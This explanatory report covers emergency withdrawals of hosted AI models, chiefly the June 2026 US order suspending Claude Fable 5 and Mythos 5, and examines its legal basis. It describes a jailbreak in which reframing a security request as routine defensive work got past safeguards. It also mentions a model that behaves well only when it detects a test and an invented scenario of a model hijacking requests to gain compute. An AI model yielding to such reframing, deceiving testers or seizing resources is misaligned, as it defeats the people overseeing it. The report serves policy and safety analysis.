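# Government-ordered withdrawal of AI models in an emergency

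## What is a government-ordered model withdrawal, and how is one carried out?

A government-ordered model withdrawal is a state's order that a company take an AI model already in use out of service because the state judges it dangerous. The order may cover all users or only some, and may last for days or permanently. The main example so far came on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models it had launched three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the order at 5:21 pm Washington time and disabled both models for all its customers. The company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.

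Developers also pull models on their own initiative. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it made facts up. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) cites both cases and adds that neither product had been available long enough for much other software to depend on it. A government that holds back a launch also avoids the dependence problem, because the people denied access have never had the model. US officials did this when they asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

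To block a website nationwide, the state orders internet providers to stop carrying traffic to it. The company's machines keep running, and users abroad are unaffected. OpenAI's geoblocking of Italy, another of O'Brien and colleagues' examples, falls somewhere between a block and a withdrawal, because the company itself cut off access, but only in one country.

The June order fits the definition a little awkwardly because Anthropic carried out a total withdrawal when the US government had ordered only a partial one. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown.

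### Weights, hosting and the API

A model consists of its architecture, which is the layout of the calculation, and its weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has both can run or copy the model. Fable 5 is a hosted model, which means it runs on computers that belong to Anthropic or a cloud company, and users reach it over the internet without holding the weights. People type into an app, while other software uses the API (application programming interface), sending a request that names the model ("claude-fable-5") and getting an answer back. A withdrawal is possible because the provider can refuse new requests at any moment.

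An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Downloaded copies stay in use whatever the developer does. O'Brien and colleagues left such models out of their framework because restrictions on them would be "largely unenforceable".

### Switching off a hosted model

The developer directly controls its own apps and API, so it removes the model from the menu in the apps and sets its servers to reject requests that name the model. Anthropic announced both changes in one status notice at 12:50 am UTC on 13 June (8:50 pm on 12 June in Washington). IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces the notice.

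An emergency order makes requests to a model fail, as they do when a company retires an old model, but without the advance notice. Under the retirement process described in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a "deprecated" model still works, and customers get a retirement date and a recommended replacement. Requests fail after that date.

Many customers use the model through a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft, and never deal with the developer. To withdraw the model there, the developer has to ask the cloud company to revoke access. AWS announced at 1:26 am UTC, 36 minutes after Anthropic's own notice, that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions"; IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) preserves the text. Access through the cloud companies was also restored later. When the government lifted the order, Anthropic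 gave 1 July as the date for its own services, but said only that access would return to the cloud platforms "as quickly as possible".

The withdrawal next reaches products that other companies have built on the model. On 9 June, the code-hosting service GitHub had announced Fable 5 for ten versions of its Copilot programming assistant, from desktop code editors to phone apps. On 12 June it suspended the model in all of them and kept the other Claude models running (GitHub, 2026). Use of the model is hard to trace further down the chain. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to search their internal tools, customer workflows and test systems for anything that might still call the models, including aliases (alternative names that point to a model) and software that automatically adopts the newest version.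 Such software could have switched a firm to Fable 5 without anyone there choosing it.

A withdrawal can stop an agent, a program in which a model works through a long task by itself, partway through its work. Each step needs a new request to the model, so once the model is gone the next request fails, possibly leaving half the files in a project changed and the other half not. The effect depends on how the surrounding system is designed. *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, from Cosmic, a company that sells software for managing website content, recommends agents that run on a schedule. An interrupted run then logs a failure and skips one cycle, and the website stays up. Cosmic contrasts this with always-on connections, which stop. It was advertising its own product, but the contrast follows from how the requests work.

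Users then fall back to another model only if someone has arranged it. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* warns customers that they must change their own code when a model reaches the end of its life, because migration "will not happen automatically". But Databricks, a data platform, announced that it would automatically redirect requests for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 19 November 2026. Cosmic moved its customers' agents from Fable 5 to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A redirect keeps applications running, though the substitute may behave differently, and Greenberg Traurig cautioned that a switch can require new checks against a firm's data rules, promises to customers or sector regulations.

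### What survives

A withdrawal of this kind leaves the model's weights intact on the provider's machines. Anthropic had already promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least the lifetime of the company, so that it could make old models available again. Reversing a withdrawal therefore mostly means accepting requests again at every level where someone had stopped them. Some effects remain after the model returns. For example, Cosmic's agents stayed on Opus 4.8 after Fable 5 came back unless customers switched them by hand.

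Users also keep everything the model wrote for them before the cutoff, including code, documents and instructions. O'Brien and colleagues describe a user who has obtained a pathogen design from a model and circulated it widely. They write that containment of that incident has failed, though restricting the model may still prevent the next one. The developer may also keep a record of what users did. Anthropic stores the prompts and outputs of Fable 5 for 30 days to look for misuse, so it could continue to examine recent activity after access ended.

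### Milder measures

Full removal is the most extreme of a range of options, which O'Brien and colleagues sort into five classes. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a later report from the same institute, describes these classes as a spectrum of options that developers can combine as needed.

| Measure | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocks particular people or groups, or admits only those on an approved list |
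| Limits on frequency | Caps the number of requests, users or connected applications |
| Limits on capability | Filters dangerous outputs, shortens the text the model can take in at once, or stops customers from training it further |
| Limits on use | Bans high-stakes applications, or cuts the model off from the web and other tools |
| Shutdown | Pulls the model from the market, powers off its machines, destroys it, or bars its return until independent reviewers approve |

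Within the last class, destroying the model is the one step that nobody can undo.

Anthropic launched the two models with several of the milder measures in place. Separate AI systems screened requests to Fable 5, and Opus 4.8 answered those that touched on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. This rerouting happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Only a small group of approved organisations could use Mythos 5, which had the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with some safeguards lifted.

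The June order was written as a limit on users, but it led to a shutdown because it took effect immediately and Anthropic "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A government can get a milder measure than a shutdown only if the developer has already built the tools to carry it out.

### The legal terms

The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) describes export controls as restrictions on who can receive or use a technology. More exactly, they are rules that require a government licence before goods, software or technology go to certain places, people or uses. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats this as an export to that person's country, so a company can export technology by sharing it with a foreign employee in its own US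 office. In an "is informed" letter, the US Commerce Department tells one company that it now needs a licence for named exports, without prior rulemaking.

Sanctions are legal bans on dealing with named people, companies, sectors or countries. A general licence is a standing permission that exempts a class of dealings from sanctions or export controls.

### Five ways to measure a cutoff

Orders of this sort differ a good deal in what they achieve and what they cost. Five measures make them comparable.

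- Speed is the time from the order to the cutoff. In June about three and a half hours passed between the order and Anthropic's status notice. Some orders allow a wind-down period before the ban takes full effect, and are slow on purpose.
- Precision is the number of targets who lose access, divided by the number of all people who lose access. It falls when a company over-complies, cutting off more people or services than the order requires, usually to avoid the risk of a penalty.
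- Durability is how long the cutoff lasts before the government lifts it, a court suspends it or it lapses. The June order lasted 18 days.
- Harm to bystanders is what people who are not targets lose. A hospital and a hobbyist count the same towards precision, and very differently here.
- Evasion is the extent to which targets keep the capability anyway, by disguising who they are, by running an open-weight copy, or by substitution, which means switching to another technology that does the same job.

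Precision depends on who counts as a target. If every foreign national counts, as the wording of the June order implies, then a fair share of the people who lost access may have been targets. If the targets were people who would have used the jailbreak to attack computer systems, precision was probably close to zero, since Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access. Speed also makes precision harder to achieve, because an order that takes effect within hours leaves little time to work out which users it is aimed at.

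### "Deployment Corrections" and what came after

O'Brien and colleagues published their framework in September 2023 through the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They set it in the context of a recent US Senate hearing at which the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Senator Richard Blumenthal and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the need for ways to recall dangerous models.

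The argument for the framework is that testing a model before release is not enough. Testers cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model, and a deceptive model might behave well whenever it detects a test. A released model can also become more capable later, when people find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools. Developers therefore need a practised way of restricting a model after release. The framework adapts US government guidance on computer security incidents for this purpose.

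The framework has four stages. In preparation, the developer identifies what could go wrong, sets the thresholds that trigger action, and establishes who may decide. It also agrees fallbacks with customers whose work is safety-critical: continued access through an approved list, an older model, ordinary software, or human staff. Monitoring means watching for signs that usage or behaviour has crossed a threshold. Execution involves containing the incident and then repairing its cause. Recovery includes deciding whether to restore the model, and the framework calls for "an extremely high bar" if the model has proved capable of catastrophe.

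One invented scenario shows why it matters to settle beforehand who can shut a model down. A model starts hijacking other users' requests to get itself more computing power. Once more than 3% of answers draw complaints, an automatic rule cuts off all but a few essential customers. By 5 am the security team has concluded that someone or something has hacked the system. The chief executive and the head of security are both asleep, so the team's leader consults the plan and shuts the model down without them.

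According to the paper, a company might hesitate to shut down a model because doing so breaks customers' applications and drives those customers to competitors. In some industries, a shutdown could also lead to deaths. The paper calls for contracts that allow the developer to restrict a model and that include exceptions to guarantees of continuous service, so that pressure from customers does not lead the company to restore a dangerous model too early. An appendix adds cloud companies as a second place to enforce a shutdown, with a direct phone line to law enforcement.

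Governments play a supporting role by receiving alerts, helping to coordinate, and perhaps requiring companies to have plans, while the developer sees the evidence and chooses the measure. In June 2026 the government made the decision instead, and Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A developer in that position can hardly choose the smallest measure that would deal with the danger.

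Parts of the framework have since become normal practice, though not necessarily because of this paper. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies and lists conditions for halting deployment among their shared components. The commitment is to stop deploying models if dangerous capabilities emerge before the right protections are ready (METR, 2025).

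Public rules have followed. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare several of them:

- The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025, which is voluntary but helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act, asks for risk tiers set in advance and for reports within two days of serious, irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure.
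- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish and follow a safety framework, and report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar demands and a 72-hour deadline.
- China's guidelines for generative AI services, final since September 2025, define four levels of severity and four stages of response. The stages closely resemble those of O'Brien and colleagues, although they come from China's general law on emergencies.

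Zhang and colleagues say they are more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in fire escapes, and most of these rules have a similar emphasis, concentrating on testing, planning and reporting. The fallbacks and contract terms that O'Brien and colleagues wanted for customers seem to have made less progress. After the June cutoff, Greenberg Traurig was still advising businesses to find out which of their systems used the models.

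## What happened when the US government ordered Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off?

Anthropic and the Trump administration had been in dispute for months before the June order. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Claude for "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When they failed to agree, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which it had never done to an American business before. Anthropic went to court over the label. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this dispute and a later one over who could use Mythos as the background to the June order.

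Mythos models are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April, Anthropic gave the first one only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could patch their systems before attackers had similar tools. The government later approved a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 others. The administration suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. But they also relay Washington Post reporting that the longer list had damaged officials' trust, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released.

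### The launch on 9 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. It had paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks many forbidden abilities at once. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, SecurityBrief Asia reported. Anthropic had also tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute. The company warned at launch that people would probably still find some jailbreaks.

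It is uncertain whether the government agreed to the launch. A source close to the company told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that Anthropic had given notice several times and that officials had not objected. In a Reuters story carried by the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had approved the release. Both claims come from Anthropic's side. No law required approval. An executive order of 2 June had asked for voluntary testing of advanced models before release and explicitly avoided a licensing system, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

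### Amazon's report

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, began testing Fable 5 straight after the launch. They gave it code containing flaws that were already public or that they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems, but complied when the researchers presented the task as routine defensive work. They then went through several manual steps to turn the results into test scripts. This account comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. Anthropic had shown her the researchers' paper, and she wrote in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it.

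Amazon notified Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent was leading the government's response to Mythos because cyberattacks threaten the financial system. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told him about the jailbreak and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models.

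Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Fox Business reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that five other companies had also found the workaround. Neither outlet named the companies, so it is hard to know whether they had tested the model independently or were passing on Amazon's concern.

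### Friday 12 June

Accounts of that day's phone calls conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 pm, Washington time, in which the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving details. Accounts also differ on whether Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could be reached. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had said he was at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

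David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his lead official on AI, gave the fullest public version of the government's side in a post on X the next day. He wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the government had then imposed the controls "reluctantly". In the opening of the post, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks presents all this as what he believes after conversations with people inside and outside government, so at least some of it was second-hand.

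A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything. The two accounts may be partly compatible. Anthropic's side says the company spent part of Friday telling officials that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things, and that it left both models running after the 90 minutes had passed. So it did decline to withdraw Fable 5 on request. Whether it also refused to attempt a fix depends on whether officials had told it enough to try one, which the two sides dispute.

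Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting on Trump's instructions, called Amodei to say that a letter was coming. Anthropic received it at 5:21 pm. The law firm Mayer Brown identifies it as an "is informed" letter in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). "Until further notice", Anthropic had to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's copy of the letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also covered transfers to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach.

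He gave little explanation. Reuters, which also saw the letter, reported that he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. Bloomberg found nothing in the letter to show why the restrictions were necessary. Lawyers soon questioned whether export-control law covered a hosted model.

Users lost access by about 10 pm. The total shutdown went further than the letter required, but officials wanted this. Amodei called Lutnick back that night and said the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). His reply makes it harder to attribute the shutdown simply to a nervous company over-complying.

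### How serious was the jailbreak?

Sacks argued that Mythos was in effect a cyberweapon and that only safeguards separated Fable 5 from it, so a way around those safeguards was serious by definition. He added that Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon and was now putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

Anthropic's reply depends on how its safeguards work. Classifiers, the AI systems that screen users' requests, make mistakes, so Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, and for Fable 5 it made this safety margin wider than for any earlier model. It sorts jailbreaks by how far they get:

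- A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifiers should have blocked, but only within the safety margin or a little beyond it, where harm is unlikely.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

Anthropic put Amazon's technique in the first group, and supported this by giving the same tasks to other models. Its older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities Fable 5 had found. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. All eight models Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had not mentioned this exploit in its statement of 12 June, which described only the discovery of a few minor, already known flaws.

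These results are good evidence that Amazon's researchers got nothing special out of Fable 5, but weaker evidence about what someone else could have got with the same method. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, while Fox Business reported that it "opened the full cyber abilities" of the stronger model. One could settle this by testing whether the technique lets Fable 5 exploit a flaw that Mythos 5 can exploit but weaker models cannot. Neither side appears to have published such a test.

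Moussouris agreed with Anthropic. She wrote that the researchers had asked for the kind of help software defenders need every day, and that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. Anthropic chose to show her the paper, which is a reason for some caution, but she also sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee and has long experience reporting software flaws. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. According to Moussouris, the other signatories had not read the paper, so the letter shows how much the profession valued the models but is weak evidence about the jailbreak itself.

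Officials also gave reasons for the order that were unrelated to Amazon's technique. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. If either was the real concern, a better classifier for Fable 5 would not have resolved it.

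### Two weeks of talks

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. According to press accounts, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible for any current model.

On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what technical evidence the order was based on, whether anyone had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, and who could decide to restore access and by what criteria. They requested answers by 26 June. The government had published no criteria for lifting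 the order, so Anthropic had to negotiate with officials to find out what would satisfy them.

A US official later described these negotiations to Axios. Anthropic arrived wanting to prove it had already resolved the issue. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, and the NSA told Anthropic its changes were not good enough, and the company made more. The agency heads then gradually gave their approval. The White House science office, the Treasury and the national cyber director also took part. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief compute officer, went through the models' behaviour line by line with government specialists.

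### The letter of 26 June

Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. In a letter to Brown on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that "certain trusted partners" could now have access. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, Annex A, or to their foreign employees. Its own foreign employees could also use the model again. The list included more than 100 US institutions, among them large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

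The exemption made the restriction much more targeted than the first order. It depended on which organisation users worked for, so nobody had to check their individual nationalities. This approach would not have worked for Fable 5, which had been open to the general public, and the controls on that model stayed in force.

Lutnick reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements" if circumstances changed, and to alter the list of organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. An organisation on the list could therefore lose access again without doing anything wrong. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) reports that all other requirements would "remain in effect until further notice".

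### What Anthropic changed

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how many more, but promised to reduce the errors over the following weeks. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt at a fix would weaken the model for defenders, and she seems to have been at least partly right. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the report, users lost some of Fable 5's usefulness and gained very little security.

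CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". This is in some tension with the official's statement that CAISI had found the first round of changes insufficient, but both could be true, because safeguards can be strong in general and still have a particular gap. If CAISI's researchers did think the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong, though, the case for an emergency order looks weaker.

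Anthropic also made several promises to the government. It will give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It will notify them quickly of significant jailbreaks and show them its misuse reports before publication. It will also assign staff and a large amount of computing power to joint research, and help write a voluntary, industry-wide security standard. It set no dates for these promises, some of which continue work it had been doing with the government for nearly two years.

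Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many different attacks it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first of these. In the argument of 12 June, such a scale would have given both sides something more definite to discuss than whether the flaw was "serious". But Anthropic started drafting it just after losing that argument, and a government might reasonably want a say in how the criteria are weighted.

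### The lifting of the controls

Lutnick ended the restrictions on 30 June. He wrote on X that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" and that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export or transfer either model, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". He did not say which changes had persuaded officials.

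Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, at first only on Anthropic's own services. Access to Mythos 5 widened more slowly. Although the licence requirement had ended, Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government about access for the remaining Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad. On 3 July, Axios wrote that it was still uncertain when and how allied countries would get Anthropic's models. Informal agreement with Washington evidently still mattered after the formal restriction ended.

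The portion of Lutnick's 30 June post that Fox Business quotes does not repeat the reservations in his previous letter. He had little need to repeat them, because the department can send a new letter as it sent the first one. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House hearing in July that the June letter had not gone through a review by other agencies and did not require one. The executive order sets out a route for companies that it describes as voluntary, but Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow it, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

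### Did the government single Anthropic out?

Many people suspected that the administration was punishing a company it disliked. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, encouraged that suspicion two days after the order by posting that events had shown his expulsion of Anthropic to be "the right move". But his department did not issue the order, so the post is better evidence of hostility in the administration than of Lutnick's motives. Sacks had previously accused the company of being "woke" and of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it.

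Lutnick's letter applied only to Anthropic, although Jassy had warned Bessent about all frontier models and Anthropic found that two OpenAI models and Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report. The four House members asked whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard, and requested the results if it had. Asked in July whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler referred to CAISI's work and said the government makes independent assessments of frontier models. He also denied that the order "was based on a phone call".

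Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. An administration official told Axios that the government treated Anthropic separately because no other model had reached Mythos's level, and that any model that did would also have to go through the administration. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, so a government that doubted those safeguards had some reason to worry more about Fable 5 than about GPT-5.5, even if the two had given identical answers in Amazon's test.

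Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 under limits that officials had requested, and complained that such reviews were not sustainable. The administration was evidently willing to restrict Anthropic's main competitor too, which is further evidence against a personal vendetta.

OpenAI faced its restrictions before a general launch, while Anthropic faced an order with criminal penalties three days after one. The difference could reflect hostility toward Anthropic, or it could reflect Anthropic's response on 12 June, when officials asked it to take a model down and it argued with them. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. No other company is known to have refused such a request, so there is no case to show whether the government would have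 been more lenient with a company it liked.

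## Did US export-control law permit the June 2026 order?

US export-control law probably permitted only a small part of the order. The Commerce Department had a fair claim to control who could handle the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but a much weaker claim to control who could send the models a question, which was mostly what the order did. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the legal authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, but he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter and had to guess which powers Commerce had used. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written with access to the letter's text, describes the legal backing as "novel and uncertain".

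The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce regulate exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. Lutnick's letter relied on 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which is part of the Act, and 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), which is part of the Regulations. Both provisions allow Commerce to impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, at once and in private. But they apply only to exports and closely related movements, such as re-export from one foreign country to another, and neither gives Commerce a general power to take a dangerous product off the market.

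### Emerging technology

In the first of Section 4817's two steps, the President runs an "interagency process" to identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security, according to the text in the U.S. Code. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed the same technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread abroad. They must also give the public notice and a chance to comment, according to FindLaw's copy of the section.

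Commerce then controls exports of the technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". It may do this through interim controls, such as telling one person that an export now needs a licence, according to the text reproduced by LegalFix. Congress therefore expected Commerce to send letters like Lutnick's, and the method was sound.

The difficulty is that this provision builds on an identification in which several agencies take part, and neither the Harvard essay nor Mayer Brown's analysis mentions any earlier finding that put frontier models through that process. Kessler told Congress that the June letter had not needed a review by other agencies. That may be right for "is informed" letters in general, but not necessarily for one that relies on this provision.

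The government could reply that interim controls exist for this situation, since there is no time to hold a comment period on a three-day-old model. That is a sensible reading of Congress's intent, but it fits the statute's text less well, because "interim" describes the controls, and the identification comes before them. Commerce might have a stronger argument that the agencies need only have identified a broad category, such as advanced AI, but it would still have to show that they had done so.

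### Military intelligence

Section 744.22(b) avoids this problem because it covers any item subject to the Regulations. It lets Commerce require a licence for specific exports when it sees an unacceptable risk that the item will end up with military-intelligence users, or in military-intelligence uses, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thought public reports of the models' offensive abilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis.

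The letter went far beyond those countries. It required a licence for every "foreign person", a term that includes anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, as well as companies incorporated abroad. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before used these grounds for a worldwide requirement that applied regardless of country or end use. The Harvard essay adds that the letter did not identify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

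Commerce normally uses "is informed" letters more narrowly. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes letters that require American sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment to get licences before dealing with particular customers in China. Such letters often come before a public rule on the same subject.

The best argument for a wider reach is that diversion goes through third countries. If China's intelligence services wanted to use Fable 5, they would be unlikely to open an account from Beijing. Commerce applied this reasoning to hardware in November 2026, when it began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it saw a high risk that buyers there would pass them on (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). But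 that rule named the five countries and exempted American-owned companies that meet reporting conditions. The June letter treated Britain and Canada the same way as China, and Lutnick did not explain why the risk of diversion was unacceptable everywhere.

### Control of the weights

Both provisions require an export, so it matters what, if anything, Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein considers three candidates: the weights, the model's outputs, and access to the running model.

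He calls the weights the cleanest fit, since they are the technology itself. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule set a recent precedent in January 2025 by creating a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* summarises the rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally delete it, along with 4E091, the control-list entry for weights, until November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) covers the deletion. The entry was therefore still on the control list in June 2026, but Lutnick did not cite it.

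A control on weights would hardly have affected the public, because users of a hosted model never receive the weights. It would mainly have applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, since giving them the weights in an American office is a deemed export if the weights are controlled technology. Rozenshtein warned that this could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, let Anthropic's foreign employees work with Mythos 5 again. For that model, the government had therefore dropped the part of its order with the strongest legal basis but kept the restriction on most outside users.

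### Is access a "release"?

To reach those outside users, Commerce had to treat using a hosted model as exporting it. The Harvard essay distinguishes two ways the letter did this: by restricting "sending or taking" the models out of the United States, and by restricting their "release" to foreign nationals, including those inside the country.

Under the Regulations, a deemed export occurs when someone in the United States releases "technology" or source code to a foreign person. In a 2016 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that a release has to reveal something about the technology. A brief look at an item may not be enough, and "potential access" to it is not enough. A Canadian student in Boston who asks Fable 5 to debug a program gets an answer but sees nothing of the model's weights, architecture or source code. The Harvard essay concludes that calling this a release of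 the model is "a considerable stretch".

The rules for ordinary software support that conclusion. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people can barely read. The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code. An American company can therefore give a foreign employee in its US office a working copy of a program without making a deemed export, as long as the source code stays private. The student in Boston gets much less, because the program never reaches the student's computer.

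If the student were in Toronto, the deemed-export rule would not apply, because it concerns releases inside the United States. The exclusion of object code would not apply either, because sending object code abroad has long counted as an export. Commerce would have to show that Anthropic sent or took the model to Canada, but only text crosses the border when the student uses it. If a cloud company ran a copy of Fable 5 in a data centre abroad, putting the weights there may well have been an ordinary export. Banning that export would have closed the foreign data centre, but users in Toronto could still have reached a copy in Virginia.

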